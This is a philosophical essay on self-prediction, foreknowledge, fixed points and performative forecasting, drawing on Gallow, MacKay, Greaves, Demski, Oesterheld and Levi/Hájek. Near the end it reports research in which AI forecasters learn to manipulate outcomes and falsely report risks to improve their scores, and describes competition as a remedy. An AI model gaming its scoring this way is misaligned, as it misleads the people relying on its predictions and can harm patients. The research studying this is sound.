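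We also need to know why she would have turned right. *Why would you do that?*, a 2019 blog post on causal decision theory, raises this problem with the example of a man who keeps away from a cliff edge because he is afraid of heights. If he had gone to the edge, perhaps he would not have been afraid. Or perhaps he would have been just as afraid and gone because of a glitch in his brain, in which case he would presumably have turned round at once and sought medical advice. Neither seems to be what he has in mind when he considers whether to go. In the comments, Gallow suggests keeping the man's beliefs and desires fixed and supposing that he acts on some reason he actually has, even if it is not his best one. That works for a walker who likes swimming, and it implies that she would still have believed at breakfast that she would turn left. As the blogger replies, it works less well for someone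 who has no reason at all to do the other thing.

### Taking "I will turn left" as given

John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley (2008) argued that people may use what they know as reasons for acting. In *Knowledge* (2024), Brian Weatherson defends a version of this claim for decision tables, in which the rows are the chooser's options and the columns are ways the world might be. If the chooser knows that something is not the case, she may use a table with no column for it.

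In one of his examples, Ragnar can walk to work or take the bus. Walking is worth 0 to him if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, and the bus is worth 3 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is 0.4, walking has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the bus has 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6, so he should take the bus. If he knows that it will stay dry, he may ignore the possibility of rain, and then he should walk.

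Now suppose the walker knows that she will turn left and takes this as given at the fork. Her only reason to turn left is that her sister would otherwise wait for her in vain. But if she is going to turn left, her sister will not wait in vain, so the walker seems to have no need to worry about that. This leaves only the heat and the lake to consider, so she turns right. By relying on her belief that she would turn left, she has removed her reason to do so, and the belief is false.

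Something must be wrong with this reasoning, but it is not obvious that the mistake is calling her belief knowledge. Weatherson's principle about tables does not permit the reasoning, because the principle applies only to columns, and "turn right" is a row. "My sister waits in vain" is not a suitable column either, because whether it happens depends on the choice of row. The columns should be for things like whether her sister has come to the inn, which she may well know and may take as given.

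But Weatherson also thinks that people may take what they know as given in other reasoning, so the problem also arises outside the table. His treatment of a different case suggests one solution. Anisa has read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, and normally she knows this. She then plays a game in which she sees a red sentence, "two plus two is four", and a blue one, "the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415". She picks a colour, says whether that sentence is true, and wins $50 if she is right. Obviously she should bet on the red sentence. But if she could take the date of the battle as given, betting on the blue one would be at least as good. Weatherson concludes that she does not know when the battle was while she is playing, because what a person knows depends partly on the question she is trying to answer.

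Similarly, the walker might know that she will turn left when she is wondering what to order for lunch, but not when she is deciding which path to take. Her sister, who has no such decision to make, could know it throughout. That is a little odd, since the walker probably has better evidence about her own plans than her sister does. (Some philosophers argue on other grounds that people cannot predict a choice while they are making it.)

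It may be better to say that the walker knows but reasons badly. Weatherson holds that if someone knows a premise, we cannot criticise her for using it on the ground that it might be false, but we can still criticise her reasoning in other ways. In one of his examples, Ada sees a player kick a ball into a net at a football ground and infers that it was a goal. From this she infers that the match is real and not a film shoot. She may know that it was a goal, but she had already assumed that the match was real when she inferred this. The walker makes a similar mistake when she expects to turn left because she cares about her sister's waiting, and then uses that expectation to stop caring about it. Her reasoning would be just as bad if she were certain that she would turn left, which suggests that the fault is not a lack of knowledge.

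### Choosing after an oracle has spoken

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers choosers who have something close to that certainty. *Foreknowledge* here means knowledge caused by the future events themselves, as if a time traveller had seen them and come back to report. Suppose a woman can take either $1 or $100, and a generally accurate oracle tells her she will take the $1. Gallow argues that she should take the $100 anyway, because the prophecy changes neither what she wants nor what each choice would get her.

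If she takes the $1, she may well have known from the oracle that she would. She might then protest that it was inevitable. Gallow answers that it was known but not inevitable. She could have thought about the choice, noticed that $100 is more than $1, and become less confident in the prophecy as she watched herself reach for the larger sum. Had she taken the $100, the oracle would either have said something else or have been wrong, and in neither case would she have known that she would take the $1. (Her actual belief is sensitive only if the oracle would have said something else.)

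This advice comes from causal decision theory, which values an act by how good the things are that it would bring about, averaged over the ways the world might be. Gallow's version keeps fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. Suppose that someone is about to toss a fair coin, that a bet on heads costs $50 and pays $150, and that the oracle foretells tails. If the chooser works out what betting would bring about from the coin's chances alone, she gets

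0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25,

and she takes a bet that she knows she will lose. Jack Spencer has denied that some kinds of foreknowledge are possible in order to protect causal decision theory from cases like this. Gallow instead blames the way of working out what would happen. Since betting has no influence on the coin, it would still land tails if she bet, and she would lose $50. So she should refuse.

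When deliberating, the chooser must not hold fixed anything her choice influences, even if she knows it. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs, that nothing else is likely to blacken them, and that the oracle tells a woman that her lungs will blacken. Reuben Stern, discussing a similar case, thinks that she may as well enjoy smoking, since her lungs will blacken whatever she does. Gallow replies that she can know that her lungs will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever she does, since if she smokes, the smoking is what blackens them.

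Stern's theory keeps foreknowledge fixed while the chooser considers each option. If the oracle says that she will take the $100, then to judge how good it would be to take the $1, she would have to suppose that she takes only the $1 and also takes only the $100, which is impossible. Parfit's traveller had the same difficulty when he supposed that he paid while keeping his belief that he never would.

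The walker avoids contradiction if she follows Gallow. At the fork she may keep fixed the heat, her sister's presence at the inn, and what she believed at breakfast, because turning right would change none of them. She may not keep fixed that she turns left, or that her breakfast belief was true. So when she supposes that she turns right, she also supposes that she was wrong at breakfast, which is consistent.

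Gallow does not claim that causal decision theory handles every case of foreknowledge well. In one example, a woman must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin pays nothing either way. The oracle tells her that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If she is in fact going to flip the black coin, it will cost her $90. If she is going to flip the white one, the prophecy is about the white coin and tells her nothing about the black one, which would have been worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30 on average. So if p is her degree of belief that she will flip the black coin, its expected value is

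−$90p + $30(1 − p) = $30 − $120p.

This is negative if p is above 0.25 and positive if p is below it. So according to the theory, she should flip the white coin if she thinks she is at all likely to flip the black one, and flip the black coin if she is fairly sure she won't.

Gallow thinks this instability is a real defect, but not one that foreknowledge creates. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case with the same defect in 1978. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, who is very good at predicting people, is already waiting in the city where he predicted the man would go. The more confident the man is that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. If he follows the theory's advice as soon as he becomes confident that he will go to one city, he goes to the other, and his belief is false.

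## Beliefs that are false whenever they are held

The man who must go to Aleppo or Damascus avoids whichever city he expects to reach, because Death will be waiting there. People can also act against their expectations on principle. For example, a boy who chooses between porridge and prunes every morning might have a policy of doing the opposite of whatever he believes he will do.

1. Suppose he believes that he will eat porridge. Then he eats prunes, so his belief is false.
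2. Suppose he believes that he will eat prunes. Then he eats porridge, so his belief is false.
3. A person can know only what he believes, and only what is true.
4. So he does not know that he will eat porridge, and he does not know that he will eat prunes.

Better evidence would not help the boy know what he will eat. If his mother showed him a record of what he had eaten on a thousand similar mornings, and this convinced him that he would eat porridge, he would eat prunes. His belief cannot be knowledge, because he always makes it false. The walker at the fork could have made her belief false but didn't, so her belief could be knowledge.

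The argument covers only beliefs that he still holds when he chooses. He may correctly believe on Monday that he will eat porridge on Friday, if he has forgotten that belief by then. He can also know that he will eat one or the other, and after breakfast he can know which he ate.

Now suppose he has no opinion one morning, and he always eats prunes when he has none. His sister, who knows this, can know that he will eat prunes, as long as she keeps quiet. If she tells him and he believes her, he eats porridge and she was wrong. He cannot work it out for himself either. He may know his policy and notice that he has no opinion, which together imply that he will eat prunes. But once he draws that conclusion, he has an opinion, so his premise that he has none is no longer true, and he eats porridge.

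### A box that flashes the wrong light

A simple machine can do the same thing. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Ismael calls this a *counterpredictive device*, and any programmer could build one. (Logicians have given a similar habit to agents that prove things about their own programs: the chicken rule tells such an agent to take at once any act it proves it will not take.)

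The box raises a puzzle about determinism. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence could calculate the whole future if it knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. Suppose such an intelligence has to predict which light will flash and enter its prediction into the box. If the universe is deterministic, the laws and the universe's earlier state settle which light will flash, so the intelligence should be able to work it out. But the box flashes the other light whatever the intelligence enters.

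Ismael concludes that determinism is compatible with the box, but does not imply that anything inside the universe could predict everything in it. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if it is complete, because a body missing from the list could exert a force that changes the outcome. Someone inside the universe could keep adding to the list forever without learning that it was complete. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so the events that settle what the box will do in a minute include some that cannot yet have affected the predictor.

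This explains why no predictor could have all the information, but having it would not solve the problem, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. To work out which light will flash, the predictor must first work out what it will enter, and once it has done that, it has a reason to enter something else. Ismael calls this *prediction from within*. Prediction from without is straightforward. An observer outside the universe who did not affect it could calculate that the predictor will enter "green" and that the box will then flash red.

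The predictor is still better off than the boy, because the box responds only to what the predictor enters. If the predictor is willing to enter something it doesn't believe, it can enter "green" and know that the light will be red. The boy's policy responds to his beliefs, so he cannot avoid the problem by hiding them.

### MacKay's scientist

Donald MacKay, a British neuroscientist, used the same sort of case to argue that people's choices are free even if their brains are deterministic. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and writes down what he sees and what will happen next. MacKay then asked what would happen if the man read this and believed it.

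If the description covers only the man's breathing, the scientist can allow for the excitement of reading and write down a rate that will be correct once the man has read it. A complete description would also have to cover the part of the brain that stores what the man has just read. MacKay argued that the scientist cannot allow for this in advance, because the brain would already have to be in the state that reading the description will produce. So the description is accurate only while the scientist keeps it to himself, and the man would be wrong to believe it. MacKay called the matter "logically indeterminate" for the man. He even denied that the description was the truth, arguing that anyone would be right to believe the truth.

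The choice between porridge and prunes is MacKay's example, from *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*. If someone tells you that you will have porridge, you can agree or have prunes instead, so for you the prediction is only "an invitation to choose how to act". A sneeze is different, because past a certain point you can't stop it. MacKay accepted that an observer who said nothing to you might forecast your breakfast correctly, but thought you were no less responsible for your choice, since you had the power to falsify the forecast and lacked only the opportunity.

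In *MacKay vs. Cramer*, MacKay (1986) explained to a critic that freedom depends on whether there exists a complete prediction of your future brain state that you would be correct to believe and mistaken to disbelieve if you knew of it. It does not depend on whether anybody tells you the prediction. MacKay thought that no such prediction exists.

One reply is that a claim can be true even though it would be false if a particular person believed it. The sister's belief that her brother will eat prunes is true, though he would make it false by believing it himself. Similarly, nobody can correctly believe of himself that he is in a dreamless sleep, though many people are in one every night. So MacKay was wrong that anyone would be correct to believe a true claim. He did show that there may be truths about a man that the man himself cannot correctly believe, and the silent scientist can know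 them.

Another reply is that MacKay's argument applies to complete descriptions of a brain, not to every prediction of a choice. If someone tells a woman who loves porridge and hates prunes that she is about to choose porridge, she will probably choose it anyway. Believing the prediction changes her brain slightly but doesn't change her choice. If she would also have chosen porridge had she disbelieved the prediction, then she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. Her choice is still voluntary. She could have chosen prunes out of spite, and the prediction is true because she chooses porridge instead.

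MacKay thought that an observer who adjusted his prediction for its own effect would then have to adjust for the effect of that adjustment, and so on without end. But in MacKay's own breathing example, the scientist finds a figure that is still right after the man has read it. Whether such a figure exists depends on how the person responds.

### Degrees of belief

The boy's beliefs were all or nothing, but an agent can also believe to some degree that an event will happen. A *response function* f gives the chance f(p) that the event will happen if the agent believes it will to degree p. A *fixed point* is a degree of belief that equals the chance it produces, so that f(p) = p.

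Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, described several such cases in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In one, Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence, and she cannot fake this. Her chance of promotion is 1 − p, where p is her degree of belief that she will get it. If she is 90% confident, for example, her chance is 10%. Her confidence equals her chance only when p = 0.5.

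If Alice's degree of belief that she will be promoted is 0.5, it exactly matches her chance of promotion, but she does not know whether she will be promoted. Even if she is, she did not know beforehand that she would be, because she thought it no more likely than not. Full belief would not have been knowledge either, since it would have reduced her chance to zero. If she understands her boss, she can know that her chance is 0.5, just as a traveller can know that she would pay with probability 0.9, but this is knowledge of a chance and not of what will happen.

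In another of Greaves's cases, Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Here f(p) = p, so every degree of belief is a fixed point. Any level of confidence Bob has will be accurate, so he cannot use accuracy to decide how confident to be.

Some response functions have no fixed point. Suppose that an event is certain to happen if the agent thinks it less likely than not, and certain not to happen otherwise:

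f(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

The function returns only 0 or 1, so a fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, gives the example of a self-referential sentence that is true exactly when the agent's probability for it is below ½. The boy has the same response function if he goes against even a slight leaning and eats prunes when he has none. If he is exactly 50% confident that he will eat porridge, his chance of eating it is zero. Unlike Alice, he cannot even hold an accurate degree of belief about what he will do.

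The jump at 0.5 rules out a fixed point. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it must have at least one. The difference f(p) − p equals f(0) at p = 0, which is at least 0, and f(1) − 1 at p = 1, which is at most 0. Because the difference is also continuous, it must be 0 somewhere in that range, and there f(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the same result for beliefs about several events at once.

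A fixed point can be hard to use if f is very steep. Suppose that f falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. Then 0.5 is a fixed point, but an agent could hardly use it, because at a degree of belief of 0.501 the chance is only 0.45.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Some social scientists had doubted that a published forecast of human behaviour could be correct, because people would react to it. In 1954, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections, used this mathematics to argue that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some forecast will be correct once people have reacted to it.

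Suppose that a candidate would win 62% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters dislike backing a favourite. She loses a fifth of a percentage point for every point a published forecast puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 62%, she gets 59.6%, and the pollster is wrong. If the pollster publishes 60%, she loses two points and gets 60%, as forecast.

Because this fixed point is a share of the vote rather than a chance, a pollster who understands the voters well enough can know that the candidate will get 60%, and can say so in public. Alice cannot similarly know whether she will be promoted, because her only fixed point is a chance of one half.

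The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the pollster must know how voters will react. The continuity condition is also an idealisation, since votes come in whole numbers. Grunberg later defended the result in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), claiming that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. In the model in Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), however, a statistically correct public prediction of an economy under uncertainty may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

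### Choosing among fixed points

Bob has the opposite problem from the boy, because he has too many fixed points. If he wants to live, it seems sensible for him to be certain that he will get across, since he will then be right. Demski's essay develops this thought into *fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, an idea it credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The agent starts with a view of how the world responds to its probabilities, and then settles on probabilities that meet two constraints:

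- *Epistemic constraint*: the probabilities must be a fixed point of the response function, as the agent understands it.
- *Instrumental constraint*: among the fixed points, the agent must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

So Bob should be certain of success, and Alice should have a degree of belief of 0.5. Alice might object that she would do better to be certain of failure, because then she would be promoted. But if she adopts that belief to be promoted, she presumably expects it to work, so she isn't certain of failure, and her boss responds to what she really thinks.

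FixDT can also treat ordinary acts as self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose that a robot's motor starts if the robot is sure that it will start, and stays off if the robot is sure that it won't. Both beliefs are then fixed points, and the robot turns the motor on by settling on the belief that it will start. (The philosopher David Velleman had already proposed that a person's intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs.)

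Demski's main worry is about learning. Someone has to tell the robot how the motor responds to its beliefs, or it has to find out for itself, and it observes only whether the motor starts, never the chance that it will. An example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, helps to show why this is hard. A newspaper publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

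f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 0.65, the chance is about 0.66. If it corrects its forecast to 0.66, the chance rises a little further, and repeated corrections take it towards 0.9. If it starts at 0.5, the chance is about 0.48, and corrections take it down towards 0.1. So 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby forecasts, and 0.6 repels them.

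Demski argues that an agent can learn attracting fixed points but apparently not repelling ones. Demski's agent combines several hypotheses about how the world responds, and gives more weight to those that pull its forecast towards what then happens. When the forecast is near an attracting point, the actual chance is even closer to that point, so hypotheses that pull the forecast towards it gain weight. Near a repelling point, the actual chance is further away than the forecast, so hypotheses that pull the forecast towards the point lose weight. This is a problem if the agent would most prefer the repelling point.

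Learning can fail even at an attracting point, because a false hypothesis may keep the agent from ever trying it. Suppose that the newspaper gives equal weight to the correct formula and to the false hypothesis that the chance of a run is always halfway between its forecast and 0.9. The combination has only one fixed point, 0.9. Both hypotheses predict the same thing there, so the newspaper can't learn which is correct, and it never discovers that it could truthfully have published 0.1. But if it gives the false hypothesis a weight of only 10%, the combination also has a fixed point at about 0.19. When the newspaper publishes 0.19, the correct formula predicts a 15% chance of a run and the false hypothesis predicts 55%. Runs then happen 15% of the time, so the false hypothesis loses weight. The newspaper can therefore learn about the lower fixed point only if it starts out willing to publish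 something near it.

Demski presents these as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof that FixDT must fail. A reader's comment under *FixDT* sketches a model that supports the claim about attracting points. An agent sees two devices, each with two positions. It controls one and the other is a fair coin, but it does not know which is which. The device it controls exaggerates its beliefs, so that if it believes to degree 0.6 that the device will take one position, the chance of that position is about 0.79. The two extremes are then attracting points, and the reader argues that the agent will find out which device it controls and use it. If the device instead damps the agent's beliefs, so that 0.6 produces a chance of about 0.504, there is only one fixed point, and so the agent has nothing to choose between.

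Engineers could therefore help a robot by building motors that exaggerate its beliefs toward good results. Demski finds this unsatisfying because the motor would then have to determine which results are good, and a motor that can do that might as well make the decision.

### Paying for accuracy

Perhaps an agent that tried to be accurate would settle on a fixed point without any special constraint. Statisticians measure accuracy with *scoring rules*. The Brier rule, for example, gives a forecaster who reports a probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who has no effect on the event gets her best expected score by reporting her real opinion. It is *strictly proper*, as the Brier rule is, if every other report has a worse expected score.

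This works for Alice. Her chance of promotion is 1 − p, so her expected penalty is (1 − p)³ + p³, which is lowest at her fixed point, 0.5. But Greaves showed that a concern for accuracy can also favour a plainly false belief. Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child on the grass. If she fully believes what she sees, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. The best she can do is believe to degree 0.5 that each will come out, for a total expected penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child on the grass, she gets a penalty of 1 for that belief, but all ten will come out and she can be certain of it, so her total penalty is only 1.

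Emily accepts one false belief in exchange for ten accurate ones. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the problem does not depend on such exchanges, because it also arises when a forecaster reports a single probability. Suppose that the chance of a bank run is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, where p is the published forecast. The only fixed point is 0.8, and a forecaster who reports it has an expected Brier penalty of

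0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If she reports 0.95 instead, the chance of a run rises to 0.8375, and her expected penalty is

0.8375 × 0.05² + 0.1625 × 0.95² ≈ 0.149.

So she does better by exaggerating. Her report is less accurate, but it makes a run more likely, and nearly certain events are easier to forecast than events that could go either way. With this function, the best possible report is 0.95, although she knows the real chance is lower.

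No strictly proper scoring rule avoids this altogether. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function that has its only fixed point at that probability but gives some other report a better score. They also prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 random response functions, the distance between the best report under the Brier rule and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10.

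If an event has two outcomes and we know a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence it, we can design a scoring rule under which the forecaster's best report is as close to the actual chance as we like. But such a rule must penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than the same errors at others. A newspaper might have to pay its forecaster millions for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like.

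One can also change the forecaster's aim. Suppose she treats the current chances as given when she chooses her report, lets the report affect the chances, and then revises it in the same way. She no longer tries to influence the event. Her reports may never settle, but if they do, they settle at a fixed point, and which one they reach depends on where she started.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025) gives an example in which no forecast matches the risk that results from it. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecast is 90%, they get the care and their risk is 20%, but if the forecast is 20%, they don't get it and their risk is 90%. The response function jumps at the threshold and has no fixed point, so a forecaster who keeps correcting herself moves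 back and forth across it. A forecaster who wants the best score reports exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die, so her forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

Asking for separate forecasts of the risk with and without extra care does not fully solve the problem. Neither forecast can influence the outcome it is about, but together they still influence which treatment the hospital chooses. The forecaster does best by truthfully reporting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the extra care, so nobody tests the false forecast.

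Hudson, whose main concern is AI systems that make predictions for people, proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much more accurate she is than the others. If one of them steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, the others benefit just as much, so she gains nothing. Hudson proves that if the forecasters all know the true risks, and the hospital follows the most favourable forecast for each treatment, it will choose the treatment it would prefer if it knew the risks itself. When Hudson trained models in a simple simulated environment, competition made their predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. Competition gives forecasters much less reason to be accurate about the treatment the hospital does not choose, because their scores depend only on what happens to patients under the chosen treatment.

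## Knowing one's own choice while still deciding

Few people are like the boy who never eats what he expects to eat. In an example adapted from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), a woman is choosing between red and white wine with dinner. She has ordered red on about seven visits in ten, so the waiter thinks it 70% likely that she will order red tonight. She knows her record as well as he does. Yet the philosophers of rational choice Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that she should not share his estimate while she is deciding, a view Levi expressed by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

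### Probabilities for one's own options

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this idea. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Under either thesis, the waiter may keep his 70%, and she may estimate what she will order next week, since she isn't choosing that yet. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, slightly corrects the weak thesis by allowing her to be certain that she will order one wine or the other, as long as she isn't certain which.

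The weak thesis comes close to describing what it is to be undecided. The strong thesis is more surprising. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things one can do as one pleases, but Hájek answers that he does not. A person who is still choosing is uncertain what she will do, and people normally use probabilities to represent uncertainty. She can apparently also judge that she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine and then port, and that either is more likely than ordering a shot of petrol.

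The ban would also spread to other beliefs. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a probability for going to Iraq, he may not have one for his wife's worrying either. Rabinowicz shows that even conditional probabilities can bring the forbidden ones back. Suppose that a friend at the woman's table has secretly guessed her order. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that he guessed red if she orders red, and a 0.4 chance if she orders white. She also thinks there is a 0.84 chance that she will order red if he guessed red, and a 0.28 chance if he guessed white. If r is the probability that she orders red and g the probability that he guessed red, then

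r = 0.84g + 0.28(1 − g) and g = 0.9r + 0.4(1 − r).

The only solution is r = 0.7 and g = 0.75. To avoid having a probability for ordering red, she must give up at least one of the other four.

Defenders of the strong thesis can accept all this, but they need a good reason to. Spohn's reason was that probabilities for one's own acts are useless. To decide between the wines, she needs to know how much she would enjoy each, and perhaps how likely each is to give her a headache. In the usual formula, the expected value of an act A is

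EU(A) = Σ P(S given A) × U(A, S),

where the sum covers every way S that the world might be, and U(A, S) is how good it would be to do A if the world is that way. The formula has no place for the probability of A.

James Joyce, another decision theorist, agreed about the formula but saw no need to ban probabilities for acts, since they "wash out" of the calculation, though *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes him as holding that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Hájek adds Edward Elliott's point that people have many attitudes that play no part in their choices. The woman, for example, may hope for a sunny weekend although nothing she does will affect the weather.

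Sometimes the probability of an act matters, as it did for the woman who had to flip a black or a white coin. The likelier she thought she was to flip the black coin, the more she could learn from the oracle's words about how it would land. She didn't treat that likelihood as itself a reason to avoid the coin. Hájek takes cases with this structure to show that causal decision theory needs probabilities for acts. Levi concluded instead that a similar puzzle isn't a proper decision problem if we cannot state it without such probabilities. That is hard to accept about the man Death is waiting for, since he still has to go to Aleppo or Damascus.

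### Betting on what one will order

Levi and Spohn also argued from a traditional way of measuring degrees of belief. If someone would pay up to $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, and would sell it for any higher price, her degree of belief in rain is 0.7. This ratio of price to prize is her *betting rate*.

Spohn argued that people have no betting rates for their own acts. Suppose white wine is worth $4 more to the woman than red. Her friend offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. She accepts, because she would gain $5 by ordering red, which more than makes up for the wine. Suppose he instead offers a bet that costs $4 and pays $6 if she orders red. The ratio of cost to payout is still two-thirds, but she would gain only $2, so she refuses. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she would gain and not on the ratio, so no ratio can be her degree of belief.

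Rabinowicz, who gives these figures, objects that she should accept the first bet only if she is sure that she would then order red. If she might give in and order white, she could lose $10. But if she is sure that she will always do what is best for her, and can work out what that is, she is certain what she will order, which the weak thesis rules out. So Spohn's argument for the strong thesis would require the weak thesis to be false.

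A more careful version assumes only that the offer makes her more likely to order red. The offer then changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz replies that the same reasoning would rule out probabilities for her future choices, though Levi wanted to allow such probabilities. If her friend offered her a bet tonight on what she will order next month, that would also give her a reason to order red next month. We could avoid this problem by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, but that doesn't help with tonight's order if she has to bet and order at the same moment.

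Hájek thinks the fault lies in measuring beliefs with bets. He is confident every evening that he will fall asleep, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake. His confidence would drop because of the bet, so we cannot use the bet to measure how confident he was without it. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) likewise conclude that a person's degree of belief is not her betting rate, because betting on something can interfere with it.

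Levi's own argument uses a choice with a clear winner. Suppose that red wine is worth 5 points to the woman and white is worth 3, and that a bet costing 9 points pays 10 if she orders red. She now has four options:

| | Take the bet | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Order red** | 5 + 10 − 9 = 6 | 5 |
| **Order white** | 3 − 9 = −6 | 3 |

She does best to take the bet and order red, and she would lose nothing even if she paid 10 for the bet. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1. If betting rates are degrees of belief, she is certain that she will order red, and by the weak thesis white is no longer one of her options. The same reasoning removes every option that isn't among the best, so the rule "choose the best option" never excludes anything. Levi called this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and avoided it by denying that she should have probabilities for her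 options.

Rabinowicz answers that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, the woman might pay 10 points to bet and order red, but not to make the bet and then see what she orders. Levi replies that she has no such doubt, because betting and ordering red is a single option under her control. He may be right, but then the price she would pay shows what she is prepared to do, and is little evidence of how likely she thinks she is to do it.

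Levi admitted in the same paper that the argument depends on treating betting rates as degrees of belief. He also said that she could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, but they would not help her decide. This position is much weaker than his slogan suggests.

Hájek has a further objection that doesn't concern bets. Levi counted an option as available only if the chooser isn't certain that she won't take it. In the ordinary sense, an option is available if she is able to take it, and she is still able to order white when she is certain that she will order red. She can then use the rule "choose the best option" to exclude white and confirm that she is right to order red. She also need not be certain that she will choose rationally, and even if she is, she may still have to work out which choice is rational.

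### Being asked what one expects to do

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend part of Levi and Spohn's view with an argument that doesn't rely on bets. They draw on Richard Moran's observation that when a person wonders whether she believes it will rain, she normally thinks about the weather and not about her own mind. Similarly, someone who wonders what she is going to do normally thinks about what there is reason to do.

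Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast who keeps saying that he expects to order toast the next day but then doesn't order it. One morning the exasperated proprietor asks him whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. He has to decide in order to answer the first question, and once he starts deciding, the second seems to be the same question. He could try to answer the second by counting the mornings on which he has ordered toast, but that would put off the decision.

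Hájek argued that the guest should know more than the proprietor about what he will order, since he has all her evidence and can also feel which way he is leaning. Liu and Price agree that he has an advantage, but they think it is that he can settle the matter by deciding. While he is deciding, he doesn't also treat his own behaviour as something to forecast. They grant that much depends on what we call a degree of belief. He might remember the estimate he made in bed, or carry a phone that predicts his breakfast. He may also have a degree of belief that comes from having half made up his mind.

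In Brian Skyrms's 1990 theory of deliberation, having probabilities for one's options is part of deciding. An undecided person starts with a probability for each option and works out the options' expected values. She then raises the probability of any option that looks better than her present indecision, and repeats this until one option has a probability of virtually 1.

These writers can all allow predictions of later choices. For example, someone deciding whether to keep whisky in the house should consider how much of it he would drink. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against any blanket ban on using self-prediction in deliberation. It adds that how a fully rational and strong-willed person would act still matters for people who fall short of that ideal.

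So the woman with the wine list may think it 70% likely that she will order red. That doesn't give her knowledge that she will, just as a 0.9 probability of paying didn't give the traveller knowledge. But if her record had been perfect, could she have known what she would order while still deciding?

### Knowledge as freedom to act on a fact

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, defined knowledge in *Knowledge is Freedom* in a way that implies an agent cannot know its own choice while still deciding. Roughly, an agent knows a fact if it can make its actions depend on that fact in any way it likes. In this definition, a policy assigns an act to each way the agent's whole environment might be, not just to each information state.

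Suppose an agent could press a red button whatever happens, and could also press a green button whatever happens. Then it knows whether the sky is blue only if it could also press red when the sky is blue and green when it isn't. In general, we pick a policy the agent could follow for each possible answer to a question. The agent knows the answer if, whichever policies we pick, it could also follow the combined policy, which does what the policy picked for the true answer does.

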